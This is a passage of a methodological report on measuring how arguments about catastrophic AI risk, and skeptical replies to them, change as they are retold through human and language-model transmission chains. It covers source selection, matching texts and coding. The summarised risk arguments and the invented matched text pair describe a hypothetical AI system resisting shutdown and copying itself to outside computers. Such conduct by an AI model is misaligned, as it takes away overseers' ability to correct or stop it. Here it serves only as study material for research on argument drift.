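# Designing Empirical Studies of Drift in AI Risk Arguments

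## What drift in an argument is and how it can be studied

Drift is the cumulative change in an argument's content, strength or structure over successive retellings. For example, a researcher publishes an argument, a journalist condenses it, a reader explains the article to a friend, and the friend asks a language model (a program that generates text, such as ChatGPT) to turn the explanation into a post. Each retelling is based on the version before it, and few people go back to the original. By the end, the argument may be intact, or it may have lost a premise, a qualifier such as "might", or most of its reasoning.

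This report covers arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The complaint that such arguments "get distorted" is easy to make about either side, but it is too vague to test. A test needs a source text to compare against, a list of the changes that count, and a way to tell a distortion from an ordinary summary.

### Two arguments that people retell

A standard AI risk argument goes like this. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody has a reliable method for making such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. So people might lose control of it, perhaps permanently.

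The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a stronger version, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs premise by premise from a podcast interview. He argues that to guarantee permanent control, someone would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. A system that modifies itself, he says, can also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee covers them. If a failure causes extinction, nobody can try again. He concludes that the control problem effectively has no long-run solution.

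Koçak and colleagues reconstructed a standard skeptical argument from an interview with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Its premises are that people will have their own AI assistants, which will work like spam filters and be at least as smart as any system that tries to manipulate people; that technological breakthroughs have always prompted countermeasures; and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. The conclusion is that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development can manage them.

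The two arguments differ in structure as well as in conclusion. LeCun supports his conclusion with parallel lines of reasoning, so a retelling that drops one of them still gives the listener a reason to agree. Yampolskiy makes a single nested argument whose premises jointly support the conclusion, and if one is lost, the others may not be enough. The same amount of forgetting could therefore do more damage to Yampolskiy's argument than to LeCun's. This difference is particular to these two examples, since other risk arguments also have parallel lines of reasoning, but researchers who ignored it could mistake a difference in structure for a difference in how people treat the two sides.

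They also tend to appear in different places. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that develop the skeptical position systematically; skeptics mostly make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and posts.

### Bartlett's chains

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett observed drift as it happened, using a method he called serial reproduction. He published the experiments in *Remembering* (1932). As Wagoner (2015) describes in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, a participant read a text twice at ordinary speed, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it out from memory. The next participant read only that version and did the same, and so on. Researchers now call this design a transmission chain, in which each retelling is a step.

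Bartlett had already studied how one person's memory of a text changes over time. *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter from a reissue of his book, introduces a new method for studying the combined effect of many people's successive reactions, which he says give a rumour or story its final form within a group.

His best-known material was a Native American story, *The War of the Ghosts*. Near its end, a wounded man falls down at sunrise and something black comes out of his mouth. In one chain that Wagoner reproduces, this became a black thing that rushed out, then a great black thing that flew out. A later participant wrote that the man's soul fled black from his mouth. Later versions dropped the blackness, then the mouth, and the soul became a spirit that left the world. In the last version, the man simply dies. Most of the steps seem minor compared with the one before, and the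 full change is visible only when the researcher compares the last version with the original. A study of drift therefore has to compare every version with both the source text and its predecessor.

Bartlett also ran argumentative passages through chains, and these are more relevant here than "The War of the Ghosts". He concluded that under his conditions arguments tend to be "reduced to a bald expression of conventional opinion". Wagoner notes that stories often gained explanatory links as participants tried to make sense of them, whereas arguments lost theirs. Bartlett also recorded opinions and conclusions that had turned into their opposites. If arguments about AI risk change in the same way, people will pass on the verdict ("AI is dangerous", "the fears are overblown") without the reasons for it.

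Bartlett published selected chains and chose not to include statistics, for which later psychologists have criticised him. Wagoner defends the approach as a legitimate study of single cases, but the chains cannot show how often an argument loses its reasons. Later work supports part of Bartlett's account. *Bartlett revisited*, a controlled comparison using word lists, found that recall held steady when one person recalled the list repeatedly but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Word lists have no premises, though, so the study could not test whether premises are lost. Some things also barely drift, and Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke, in *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, report from 19,086 retellings that people kept a story's emotional tone with some precision.

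### Tracing retellings in published text

A corpus study uses texts that already exist, without assigning anyone material to read. The researcher collects later articles, posts and books that restate a source text, works out which drew on which, and compares each with the original.

Bartlett's own reputation is a small example of drift. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall compare passages from psychology textbooks and research papers with what he wrote. The later authors widely credit him with the view that remembering is inherently unreliable. One of his own summaries makes the milder claim that what passes for reproduction is really construction "far more generally than is commonly admitted". But elsewhere in the same book he wrote that remembering is "hardly ever really exact", and Ost and Costall grant that he sometimes overstated his findings. A textbook author who repeats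 the stronger sentence reports Bartlett's words accurately but still misreports what his experiments support. Researchers therefore have to decide which passage is the source before they can measure drift in published text.

### Five kinds of change

To compare a retelling with its source, a researcher divides the source into units, the smallest parts worth coding separately. A unit can be a premise, an attribution, or a hedge, which is wording such as "might" or "in some cases" that limits how strongly a claim is made. The following invented examples show five things that can happen to a unit.

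| Change | Source text | Retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a unit | AI advances spread fast and defences improve, so catastrophe is unlikely. | Defences improve, so catastrophe is unlikely. |
| Strengthening | An advanced system might resist shutdown. | An advanced system will resist shutdown. |
| Weakening | Permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. | Permanent control of a superintelligence is difficult. |
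| Addition | People could lose control of advanced AI. | People could lose control of advanced AI by 2030. |
| Change in support | Companies are racing and control methods are immature; together these make an accident likely. | Companies are racing because control methods are immature, so an accident is likely. |

The categories overlap in one case, when a retelling deletes "might". This both loses a unit and strengthens a claim, and a coding scheme should record both changes. A change in support is the easiest to overlook, because every unit can still be present. In the table's example, the retelling still includes the race, the immature methods and the accident, but it turns two separate causes into a cause and its effect. Someone who shows that companies race for some other reason would now seem to have refuted the argument.

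### Why a shorter version need not be a distorted one

Almost every retelling is shorter than what it retells. If brevity counted as distortion, every abstract would distort its paper.

Two measures help distinguish omission from alteration. Retention is the share of source units still present in a retelling, altered or not. Fidelity is the share of source units present with their meaning and strength unchanged. Suppose a source text has 20 units. If one person passes on 6 of them, all intact, retention and fidelity are both 30%. If another passes on 12 but alters half of them, retention is 60% and fidelity is again 30%. Fidelity is the same for both retellings, but dividing it by retention gives the share of retained units that are intact, which is 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

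A retelling can have a perfect ratio and still be unfair. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A retelling that kept only this comparison and his conclusion would alter neither, but it would make him sound as if he had argued from a metaphor.

So a study needs a further test, and a reasonable one is whether the source's author would accept the short version as a fair summary. The researcher can show authors short versions of their arguments without saying who or what produced them, then ask for a yes or no and which omission or change decided it. The same standard applies to risk arguments and skeptical ones.

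However, authors can misjudge summaries of their own work. They may reject an accurate summary because it exposes a weak step, or welcome one that makes them sound more certain than they were. In a 1968 remark quoted by Ost and Costall, Bartlett denied having said that literal retrieval was impossible, so he would presumably have rejected the textbook version of his views. Yet textbook writers could draw on categorical sentences he had written himself. Researchers should therefore use both the author's verdict and a coder's comparison with the text, and report any disagreement between them.

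### Three questions that a study can answer

With these distinctions in hand, the complaint about distortion breaks up into three questions.

To measure how much an argument changes, a researcher can plot retention and fidelity at each step. These measurements mean little without a control text of the same length and structure on another subject. If half of an AI argument is lost after five steps, and so is half of a matched argument about flood defences, the researcher has learned something about retelling in general but nothing specific to AI arguments.

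Changes can be large and still have no overall direction. If 20 of 40 claims become stronger along a set of chains and 20 become weaker, individual listeners are misled, but the audience as a whole does not end up more alarmed or more relaxed. A split of 35 to 5 would shift the audience as a whole. The direction of change also depends on the starting text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea of an attractor from research on cultural evolution. An attractor is a form toward which retellings converge from different starting points. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found that the attractor in chains of language models was moderate confidence. With such an attractor, retelling makes a tentative argument bolder and a bold one more tentative. A researcher who tested only heavily hedged texts would therefore report strengthening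 and might take it for a general law.

There is reason to suspect that risk arguments and skeptical arguments change differently as people pass them on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, cite earlier work in which people passed on the negative events in a story more than the positive ones. If arguments follow this pattern, the catastrophe in a risk argument should persist better than the reassurance in a skeptical one. PsyPost's *Risk perception social exchange can amplify subjective fears* describes laboratory transmission chains about the chemical triclosan, which give some further reason to expect alarm to grow.

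Bartlett's result suggests a different explanation, that arguments decay toward what the retellers already consider conventional. If so, participants who think the danger is far-fetched would distort the risk argument, while those who take the danger for granted would distort the skeptical one. Researchers who recruited from a single community could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Which method answers which question

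Transmission chains with people are the best way to find what causes drift. The researcher randomly assigns participants to a risk argument, a skeptical argument or a control text and gives everyone the same instructions. If the arguments then change differently, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, something about the texts is responsible. This experimental control is nearly indispensable for comparing risk and skeptical arguments, because published ones also differ in author, outlet, length and audience.

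Chain experiments are artificial. Bartlett thought that experimental conditions strongly favour abbreviation, but also that people in an experiment take more care than usual, so that changes in daily life would be more striking than those in his chains. These two biases push in opposite directions, and no simple correction removes both. He also conceded, in a passage that Ost and Costall cite, that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners. Much modern transmission, moreover, involves no restating. Acerbi (2022) points out in *From Storytelling to Facebook* that a chain resembles oral storytelling, in which people must understand, remember and reproduce the content, whereas sharing something online takes only the willingness to pass it on. A chain can show how an argument changes when people restate it, but which version then spreads is a separate question.

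Corpus studies show what happened to real arguments presented to real audiences, but they are much weaker at explaining why. If a newspaper article states flatly what a paper had hedged, the hedge may have been dropped by the journalist, by an editor, or by the researcher in the interview. A corpus also contains only published retellings, so it misses conversations between friends.

Chains of language models show what those models do with a text under a given instruction, but not what people would do with it. They cost little, so a researcher can repeat them hundreds of times. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave an early GPT model the material from five earlier experiments with human participants and reported biases similar to the human ones, but similarity on that material is weak evidence that models can stand in for people retelling arguments about AI. If the concern is instead the summaries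 that models write for readers, model chains are direct evidence and human chains are the proxy.

### The state of direct evidence

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the open web, in October 2026, found no published study that directly measures drift in AI risk arguments. An earlier, shorter search also found none. This is weak evidence that no such study exists, because the searches did not cover news archives, the biomedical index PubMed or the online forums where people argue about AI risk at length, and they could easily have missed a study that described its subject as "framing" or "misquotation".

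Several works come close to studying drift in arguments. An appendix to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a chain experiment that used ordinary news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions with answers for each of 100 BuzzFeed articles, and the older GPT-3.5 rewrote every article repeatedly under style instructions such as "For Teenagers". After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions again, and its accuracy gradually declined. Factual questions can detect a missing number, but they would probably not detect a missing "might" or a premise that no longer supports its conclusion. GPT-3.5 is also a poor guide to current models.

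Other researchers have studied the AI debate without following any argument as it passes from one person to the next. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combines large-scale text analysis with interviews to map how people frame AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) measures which risks news media cover in different countries and how political leaning affects that selection. Koçak and colleagues use the method closest to what a drift study needs. They break spoken arguments into premises, classify these by type, and record how they combine, but they compare speakers who disagree. A drift study would need the same breakdown for one speaker's argument and for each later retelling of it.

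## Choosing and preparing the source texts

Comparing how the two sides' arguments change requires comparable starting texts, which published ones rarely are. A researcher who took one famous text from each side would be comparing two genres as well as two positions, because the best-known risk arguments often come as numbered premises, sometimes with probabilities attached, while skeptics more often make their case in an interview or a long essay.

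### Candidate risk texts

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out a case in six premises about the years up to 2070. In plainer words than his, they are:

1. Someone will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy.
2. People will have strong reasons to build them.
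3. A system that never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than one that does but still looks worth using.
4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until almost everyone has lost power for good.
6. That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential, which is what he means by an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The product of these probabilities is about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

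Carlsmith's text is easy to divide into units because he has already divided it. In an appendix, he also restates the argument in three premises, then twice more in a "positive" form in which things turn out well. Coders could practise on these paraphrases, since any differences from the original can't be attributed to a misunderstanding of it.

Carlsmith's premises are dense, which makes them difficult to use as units. The third compares two kinds of difficulty and depends on terms he defines elsewhere. Someone can also copy his probabilities exactly and still misreport them. For example, he gives the fifth premise a 40% probability if the first four are true. Retelling this as "a 40% chance that AI disempowers humanity" would be wrong, because his figures for the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%.

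Even careful researchers change the argument when they reword it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own claims in a table and warns that the two are not identical. Carlsmith's 2070 deadline becomes "the not-too-distant future", and his comparison of how hard it is to build aligned and misaligned systems becomes a claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. The table is a good model for matching units across two wordings.

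*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list published by the research group AI Impacts, is much closer to what an experiment needs. Each argument is two to four numbered lines long, and nearly all are followed by more than one counterargument. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of better cognitive and coordination abilities, that a species with still better abilities would dominate humans in the same way, and that AI will in effect be such a species.

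But the ten arguments are uneven, and several stop before reaching a conclusion. The one about competition has only two lines, that competition can produce results nobody wants and that AI will intensify competition, so the reader has to infer that the outcome would be catastrophic. Only the argument from expert opinion includes a probability, a range of 0.4% to 5%.

The wording has also changed between versions. The August 2024 version of the opening argument had no "may" or "likely". In it, humans will build AI agents, fail to give them suitable goals, and lose the future to them. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which looks like an earlier draft, has a similar argument in which such systems will "very likely" exist, their goals "may tend" to be bad, and there is "some chance" of a bad future. A researcher who coded retellings of one version against the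 text of the other would find strengthening or weakening that no reteller had caused. The study has to save a dated copy and use only that copy.

### Candidate skeptical texts

Katja Grace, who co-wrote the ten risk arguments, also wrote one of the most thorough lists of objections. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) restates the risk case and then gives sixteen counterarguments, each with a sketch of what the world might look like if it is right. One is that some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, leave little room to outperform the best humans. Another is that much of human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, so a machine somewhat smarter than one person would not necessarily match a whole society.

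Grace's full list of counterarguments is a poor skeptical text because it is far too long and heavily hedged. She writes that she may think a given gap can probably be filled, and she ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Single counterarguments work better, and they also let a researcher draw texts for both sides from the same person's work, which removes much of the difference in reputation and style.

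The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. The essay is too long to retell in an experiment, but they restate its thesis in a paragraph of about 135 words in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI's benefits and risks materialise when people deploy it, after developers have created it. This gives society many chances to shape the outcome, so the speed of technical progress matters less than people fear. They add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

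The short paragraph is the right length and in the authors' own words, but it barely mentions their safety case, which a study of risk arguments would need. That case is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. The authors tell readers not to take them for AI skeptics, and explain that their economic and safety cases rest on largely different arguments, so a person can accept one without the other.

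*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers skeptical arguments already broken into premises and conclusions:

- **Distraction.** Talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. It has two premises, but one of them contains a list of four effects, so a coder could count two premises or five.
- **Checkpoints.** A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several points at which people could intervene. It has three premises, one of which lists five checkpoints.
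- **Human frailty.** AI threatens humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness or poor foresight, and reducing these would reduce the risk. People have other reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. It has exactly four premises, along with an intermediate conclusion.

A researcher should not assume that skeptics would endorse the paper's reconstructions of their arguments. The paper evaluates these arguments and finds the claims behind the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development. The authors also say that they do not aim for exact fidelity to any particular critic. None of this makes the reconstructions unfair.

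The paper states that Carlsmith, whom it cites in a 2024 edition, does not define existential risk, but his 2021 report defines existential catastrophe in its first sentence. This is a small slip of the kind a drift study is designed to detect. The paper proposes to use "existential risk" mainly for human extinction, whereas Carlsmith's argument also covers a future in which people survive without power. Pairing texts from these two works would therefore compare arguments about different outcomes.

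*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* replies to the ten arguments. It is an imperfect counterpart because its author, an AI researcher who admits to being mildly worried, considers the risk "absolutely real" but distant.

### Published wording or new wording

Researchers who keep the published wording of their source texts can't be accused of writing a weak argument for one side, and their results apply directly to something people read. But they also keep every difference between the two texts that the study isn't meant to test.

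New wording removes those differences, but the resulting text may not resemble any argument that people make. A text with four premises, all stated, is tidier than most arguments people hear. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, arguments typically had four to seven premises, and 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

New wording is still the better choice for comparing the two sides. The researcher can also test a smaller set of published passages. If risk arguments drift less than the other side's in the new texts but not in the published ones, the result may depend on the tidiness of the new texts, and the researcher should not generalise it.

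About 150 words is a sensible length for a source text, since it fits four premises in full sentences and takes less than a minute to read. The first reteller may lose nothing from a much shorter text, but may drop most of the argument from a much longer one, which would leave little drift to observe in later retellings. A pilot with a dozen people will reveal either problem.

### What to match

The number of premises matters most. Suppose that each premise has a 90% chance of surviving a retelling, whichever side it supports, and that premises survive independently. A four-premise argument then survives one retelling intact 66% of the time, and a six-premise argument 53% of the time. A researcher who compared a six-premise risk argument with a four-premise skeptical one would find the risk argument more fragile, and might attribute this to the audience's attitude to AI when the cause was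 the number of premises. This mistake is easy to make with real arguments, since Koçak and colleagues found slightly more premises behind pessimistic conclusions.

Carlsmith raises the related worry that, under his own method, people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Listeners could similarly find a longer argument less convincing simply because it gives them more to doubt.

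The source texts for the two sides also have to match in how their premises combine. An argument built from parallel reasons, like LeCun's, can still hold after losing a premise that would defeat a nested argument like Yampolskiy's. Both sides use both structures, so the researcher can write a version of each side's argument in each structure.

Hedges need to match in strength as well as number. Using "might" in both texts weakens the skeptical one, because the chance that a system *might* escape is already a reason to worry, while the chance that people *might* catch it is little reason to relax. "Probably" is fairer because each side then claims that something is more likely than not.

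The researcher should match the kind of number used across the source texts and, where possible, the number itself. "90%" is easier to remember than "0.4% to 5%", and a reteller may round a very small probability to zero.

Attributing a claim to someone also gives it that person's prestige. If the risk text cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the skeptical text cites a blogger, retellers may keep Hinton's claim because of his name. The simplest solution is to credit the same person in both texts, which in practice means inventing someone.

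Vividness is harder to match, because a catastrophe is the kind of negative event that people tend to pass on to others. The researcher can mention the same catastrophe in both texts, once to affirm the danger and once to play it down, and ask independent raters how easily they can picture each. But if risk arguments spread well partly because they are vivid, matching the texts removes that advantage. The experiment then shows how the two sides compare when they are equally vivid, which is a narrower question than how they compare in public. The researcher can include a few deliberately unmatched pairs to see how much matching changes the results.

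The usual formulas for reading difficulty measure the length of words and sentences, not conceptual difficulty. It is better to have people answer comprehension questions with the text in front of them. If they still misread one text more often than the other, some of the later errors on that text will be misunderstandings, and careful coding cannot separate these from drift.

### A matched pair with nine units

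The pair below follows these rules. Each column, read from top to bottom, gives a full text. The labels are P for a premise, A for the attribution, N for the probability, H for a hedge and C for the conclusion. The words that express A, N and H are in bold.

| Units | Risk text | Skeptical text |
|---|---|---|
| P1, A | **According to the economist Clara Weiss**, customers pay more for AI systems that work for weeks without supervision, so companies will keep building systems of this kind for offices, hospitals and power stations. | **According to the economist Clara Weiss**, customers pay more for AI systems that stay open to constant inspection, so companies will keep building systems of this kind for offices, hospitals and power stations. |
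| P2, N | If one of these systems learns a goal that its developers did not intend, there is a **90% chance** that the checks its owners run will miss the problem. | If one of these systems learns a goal that its developers did not intend, there is a **90% chance** that the checks its owners run will reveal the problem. |
| P3, H1 | The system will then stay in use, and it will **probably** copy itself to outside computers, because its owners would otherwise switch it off as soon as they noticed what it was doing. | The owners will then know of the fault, and they will **probably** report it to their governments, because they would otherwise have to pay for all the harm that the system did afterwards. |
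| P4, H2 | Removing the copies would mean shutting down computers in many countries on the same day, and some governments are **likely to** refuse, which would leave the system running and able to spread again. | Removing the system would mean shutting down computers in many countries on the same day, and the governments are **likely to** agree, which would leave it inactive and unable to spread any further. |
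| C | For these reasons, the danger that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI is serious. | For these reasons, the danger that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI is slight. |

Each text has 144 words and nine units in the same order: four premises, one conclusion, two hedges, one probability and one attribution. Clara Weiss and the 90% figure are invented, so the researcher has to tell participants this afterwards.

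In both columns the premises form a sequence. In the skeptical text, inspection is useless if the checks find nothing, finding a fault achieves little if the owners keep quiet, and reporting it achieves little if governments ignore the report. A more natural skeptical argument would have treated these as separate safeguards, but then its conclusion could still have stood if one premise failed.

The probability belongs in a premise because putting it in the conclusions would make them agree. One text would conclude that there is a 10% chance of losing control, and the other that there is a 90% chance of keeping it.

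The match is still imperfect. The risk text describes a machine acting against its owners, while the skeptical text describes people filling in reports, and raters will probably find the machine easier to picture. Nine units also make a coarse scale, since losing one attribution lowers retention by 11 percentage points.

### Several texts on each side

If retellers preserved this risk text better than its partner, the reason could be the image of a program copying itself, which most risk arguments do not contain. Even with a thousand participants, the study would measure the difference between these two texts very precisely but reveal little about risk arguments as a class. It needs several pairs of texts, and the analysis has to treat the texts, like the participants, as a sample.

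The ten arguments are a good source of themes because AI Impacts prints counterarguments beside them. One argument is that AI will speed up events until people have no time for meaningful choices. One counterargument is that AI will probably speed up human participation too. Researchers can expand each of these into a 150-word text with the same nine units. Grace and Young caution that some of their arguments use different concepts to describe the same route to catastrophe, so the themes should differ substantially. Speed, weapons and commercial competition would be a better selection than three versions of the argument that machines will outsmart people.

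A team that has to write and test every pair can realistically aim for about eight, although the final number depends on how much the texts turn out to differ.

### Control texts

The control texts should also include both a warning and a reassurance about a technology other than AI. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is a suitable comparison because it also involves global stakes and uncertain control. Nuclear power is less suitable because many people have already taken political sides on it.

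Suppose that after five steps average fidelity is 50% for the AI warnings and 40% for the AI reassurances. If the figures for geoengineering are 49% and 39%, people retell warnings more faithfully in general, and it would be wrong to report the gap as specific to AI. If both geoengineering figures are 45%, the gap is specific to AI, or at least absent for geoengineering.

Grace has already written something close to a control text. She restates the basic risk case with corporations in place of AI systems, to show that the argument proves too much. The structure and most of the wording stay the same, as a control requires, but a few phrases about machine learning remain. She also offers the corporate version as an objection, expecting readers to find its conclusion too strong. Retellers may alter an argument they find absurd, so a researcher would have to rewrite the corporate version until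 it was about as believable as the AI version.

### Approval by each side's advocates

One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wrote that they were concerned about AI but that none of the ten arguments explained why very well. Those arguments came from people who take the risk seriously. Opponents are even more likely to miss the point. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in their guide that the writer Scott Alexander mostly talks past them in his reply, and that the disagreements he considers central differ from the ones they consider central. They accept that he replied in good faith.

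The researcher should show each text to several people who have publicly defended the position it argues for, and ask whether they accept it as a fair short statement of an argument on their side, even if they don't think it is the best one. Without this check, critics can dismiss any result by saying the text was a caricature from the start. For example, if a skeptical text loses its reasons within two steps, skeptics will want to know whether it had good reasons to begin with.

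Advocates will ask for changes, and the changes will upset the matching. A risk advocate may object that 90% is far too high for the checks that fail. A skeptic may want a third hedge. Any change to one text should be matched by an equivalent change to the other, followed by a new round of ratings. Two rounds are probably enough. If advocates still reject their own side's text after that, it is better to drop the pair.

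### Texts that retellers already know

Participants who already know a source text can hide drift by restoring details that others dropped. Suppose one participant in a chain omits Carlsmith's 5%, and the next has read his report and puts it back. The final version looks faithful, but the number came from the second participant's memory. AI researchers are likely to do this with famous texts, and so are language models, whose training data probably include several of the works above. People can also know an argument without having read the original. For example, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) introduced "AI as Normal Technology" to readers of Thompson's newsletter a year after it appeared.

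Researchers can sometimes tell when a reteller has drawn on prior knowledge of an argument. If the source text gives Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% and a retelling gives "more than 10%", the reteller has probably remembered his later update.

One remedy is to choose a recent text. For example, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises sweeping forecasts about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The essay appeared in May 2026, so models trained only on earlier data cannot have memorised it. Models trained on later data might have, and experts who follow the debate may already know the essay.

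Newly written variants are more dependable. The researcher keeps an argument's structure and changes its details, such as the probability, the profession of the person cited or the place where the fault appears. Readers cannot have memorised the new wording, and if they slip back to the famous version, the error is visible. But they may still know the argument in general. A reader who has met the standard risk argument can guess that a system with the wrong goal will resist shutdown, and may restore P3 of the risk text without having seen it.

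A completion test measures how much of a text a reteller can fill in from prior knowledge or inference. The researcher gives the reteller the first half of the text, asks for the rest, and counts how many of the missing units appear. The test needs both a published text and a new one. If a model completes Carlsmith's argument with his trillion-dollar threshold but supplies none of the new text's particulars, it has memorised his text. If it supplies the missing premises of both texts, those premises are predictable, and a chain could recover them without any memory of the source. People should take the test after their retelling, so that it does not prompt them, and models should take it in a separate session. A low score is evidence against memorisation but does not rule it out, because a longer excerpt might have triggered the memory.

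The most workable combination is to use new variants in the main experiment and check them with the completion test. The two texts should also match in how many of their premises people can guess. If people can guess three of the risk text's premises but only one of the skeptical text's, the risk argument will seem to survive better even when retellers have forgotten both equally. In that case, the researcher should rewrite the pair, or at least report results separately for the units that people could not guess.

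Once the study is published, later models may train on its new texts. Keeping a few approved pairs unpublished allows someone to repeat the experiment on those models with texts they weren't trained on.

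## Coding what survives, changes and disappears

Once the source texts are approved, the researcher needs a codebook for turning each retelling into numbers that someone else could reproduce. It lists the source units, the codes that coders may give them, and the rules for awkward cases. The researcher should write it before the main experiment, because anyone who decides what separates a paraphrase from a distortion after reading the retellings can easily favour the expected result without noticing.

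### Five codes for each unit

Coders look for each source unit in the retelling and give it one of five codes. The examples below all restate part of P4 in the risk text, the claim that some governments are likely to refuse to shut down computers.

| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same claim at the same strength, in any words | Some governments will probably say no. |
| Strengthened | More certain, broader or more extreme | Most governments are likely to refuse. |
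| Weakened | Less certain, narrower or milder | Some governments might refuse. |
| Contradicted | Nobody could consistently believe both versions | All governments are likely to agree. |
| Omitted | Nothing in the retelling corresponds to the unit | The retelling ends before governments come up. |

The rule for contradictions adapts one from Koçak and colleagues, who treated two conclusions as conflicting only if the same speaker could not hold both. Applied to probabilities, that rule would count a change from 90% to 70% as a contradiction, because nobody can believe an outcome has both chances, but the change only weakens the claim. Probabilities therefore need a separate rule, and a workable one is to code a contradiction when the figure crosses 50%.

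Most units contain detail beyond their central claim, so the codebook should specify which parts matter. In P3, the parts that matter are that the system copies itself and why it does so. A retelling that drops only other details leaves the unit unchanged. The advocates who approved the text can check the choice of parts.

Coders mark a hedge as unchanged if the reteller swaps it for an equivalent, such as "probably" for "likely". If the new wording makes the claim more or less certain, they give the hedge and the claim the same code. If the hedge disappears, they mark it as omitted and the claim as strengthened.

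Additions go in a separate list because they have no source unit. Each gets a number when it first appears, so the researcher can follow it down the chain. If the person at step 2 adds "within ten years" and the person at step 3 repeats it, only the person at step 2 made the addition. Comparing each retelling with the one before it, preferably in a separate session, shows who added what and which lost units a later reteller restored.

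Coders judge the reasoning last. They assume that every premise in the retelling is true, then judge whether the conclusion follows better than in the source, about as well, less well or not at all. Without this assumption, a coder who finds AI takeover absurd might mark a perfectly preserved argument as broken. A further option, "no reasons given", covers retellings in which only an opinion remains, an outcome Bartlett described.

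### Premise types and unstated premises

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types, which let a researcher ask what kind of premise retellers lose:

- **Definitional:** what a term covers. "A system is out of control once nobody can switch it off."
- **Factual:** what is or has been the case. "Owners already run checks on their AI systems."
- **Forecast:** what will happen, with no explanation of why. "Hospitals will use unsupervised AI systems."
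- **Causal:** how one thing produces, prevents or changes another. "Higher prices lead companies to build unsupervised systems."
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad. "Losing control for good would be worse than any delay."

They also use three symbols for the links between premises. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow (⇒) leads from premises to what follows from them, and a caret (^) leads from a description to a judgement about it. The risk text has the structure P1 + P2 + P3 + P4 ⇒ C. Writing each retelling in the same notation makes changes in support easy to see. In the earlier example about companies racing, the plus sign between the race and the immature control methods becomes an arrow from the methods to the race.

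The researcher should assign types to the source units once, before coding begins, so that coders only have to note when a retelling changes the type, for instance when "companies will build" becomes "companies are building". Sentences often mix types. P1 starts with a fact about customers and ends with a forecast about companies, but the word "so" makes it mainly causal. With four premises per text and eight pairs, each side has only 32 premises spread over five types, so the researcher should treat any result about a single type as exploratory.

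Implicit premises are harder to code. In Koçak and colleagues' podcast corpus, speakers left more than 40% of evaluative premises unstated. The researchers infer implicit premises by assuming that the speaker means to be coherent and asking what else the reasoning requires. Yampolskiy, for example, never stated that nobody has kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely, but his argument depends on it. But different premises can often fill the same gap, and an unsympathetic coder may pick a silly one. It is safer to have a supporter and a critic of the argument each propose the missing premise, and to list only what both accept.

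Even the nine-unit risk text is missing a premise. P2 describes what happens *if* a system learns a goal that its developers did not intend, but no premise states that any system will. The danger can hardly be serious unless this is reasonably likely. The skeptical text does not need this forecast, because the danger is even smaller if no system ever learns an unintended goal. The two texts therefore differ in what they leave unstated, although they match in all nine units. The researcher could add the forecast to both texts, or keep the wording and list the forecast as an implicit premise of the risk text.

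Retention and fidelity figures should exclude implicit premises, since a reteller cannot lose a sentence they never received. If a reteller states one, coders should record it as "made explicit", not as an addition, because the reteller has understood the argument and made it clearer.

### Comparison with coding schemes for science news

Researchers who study science reporting face a similar problem with shorter texts. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, compared 800 findings from scientific papers with news reports or tweets about them. Crowdworkers with relevant degrees judged four characteristics:

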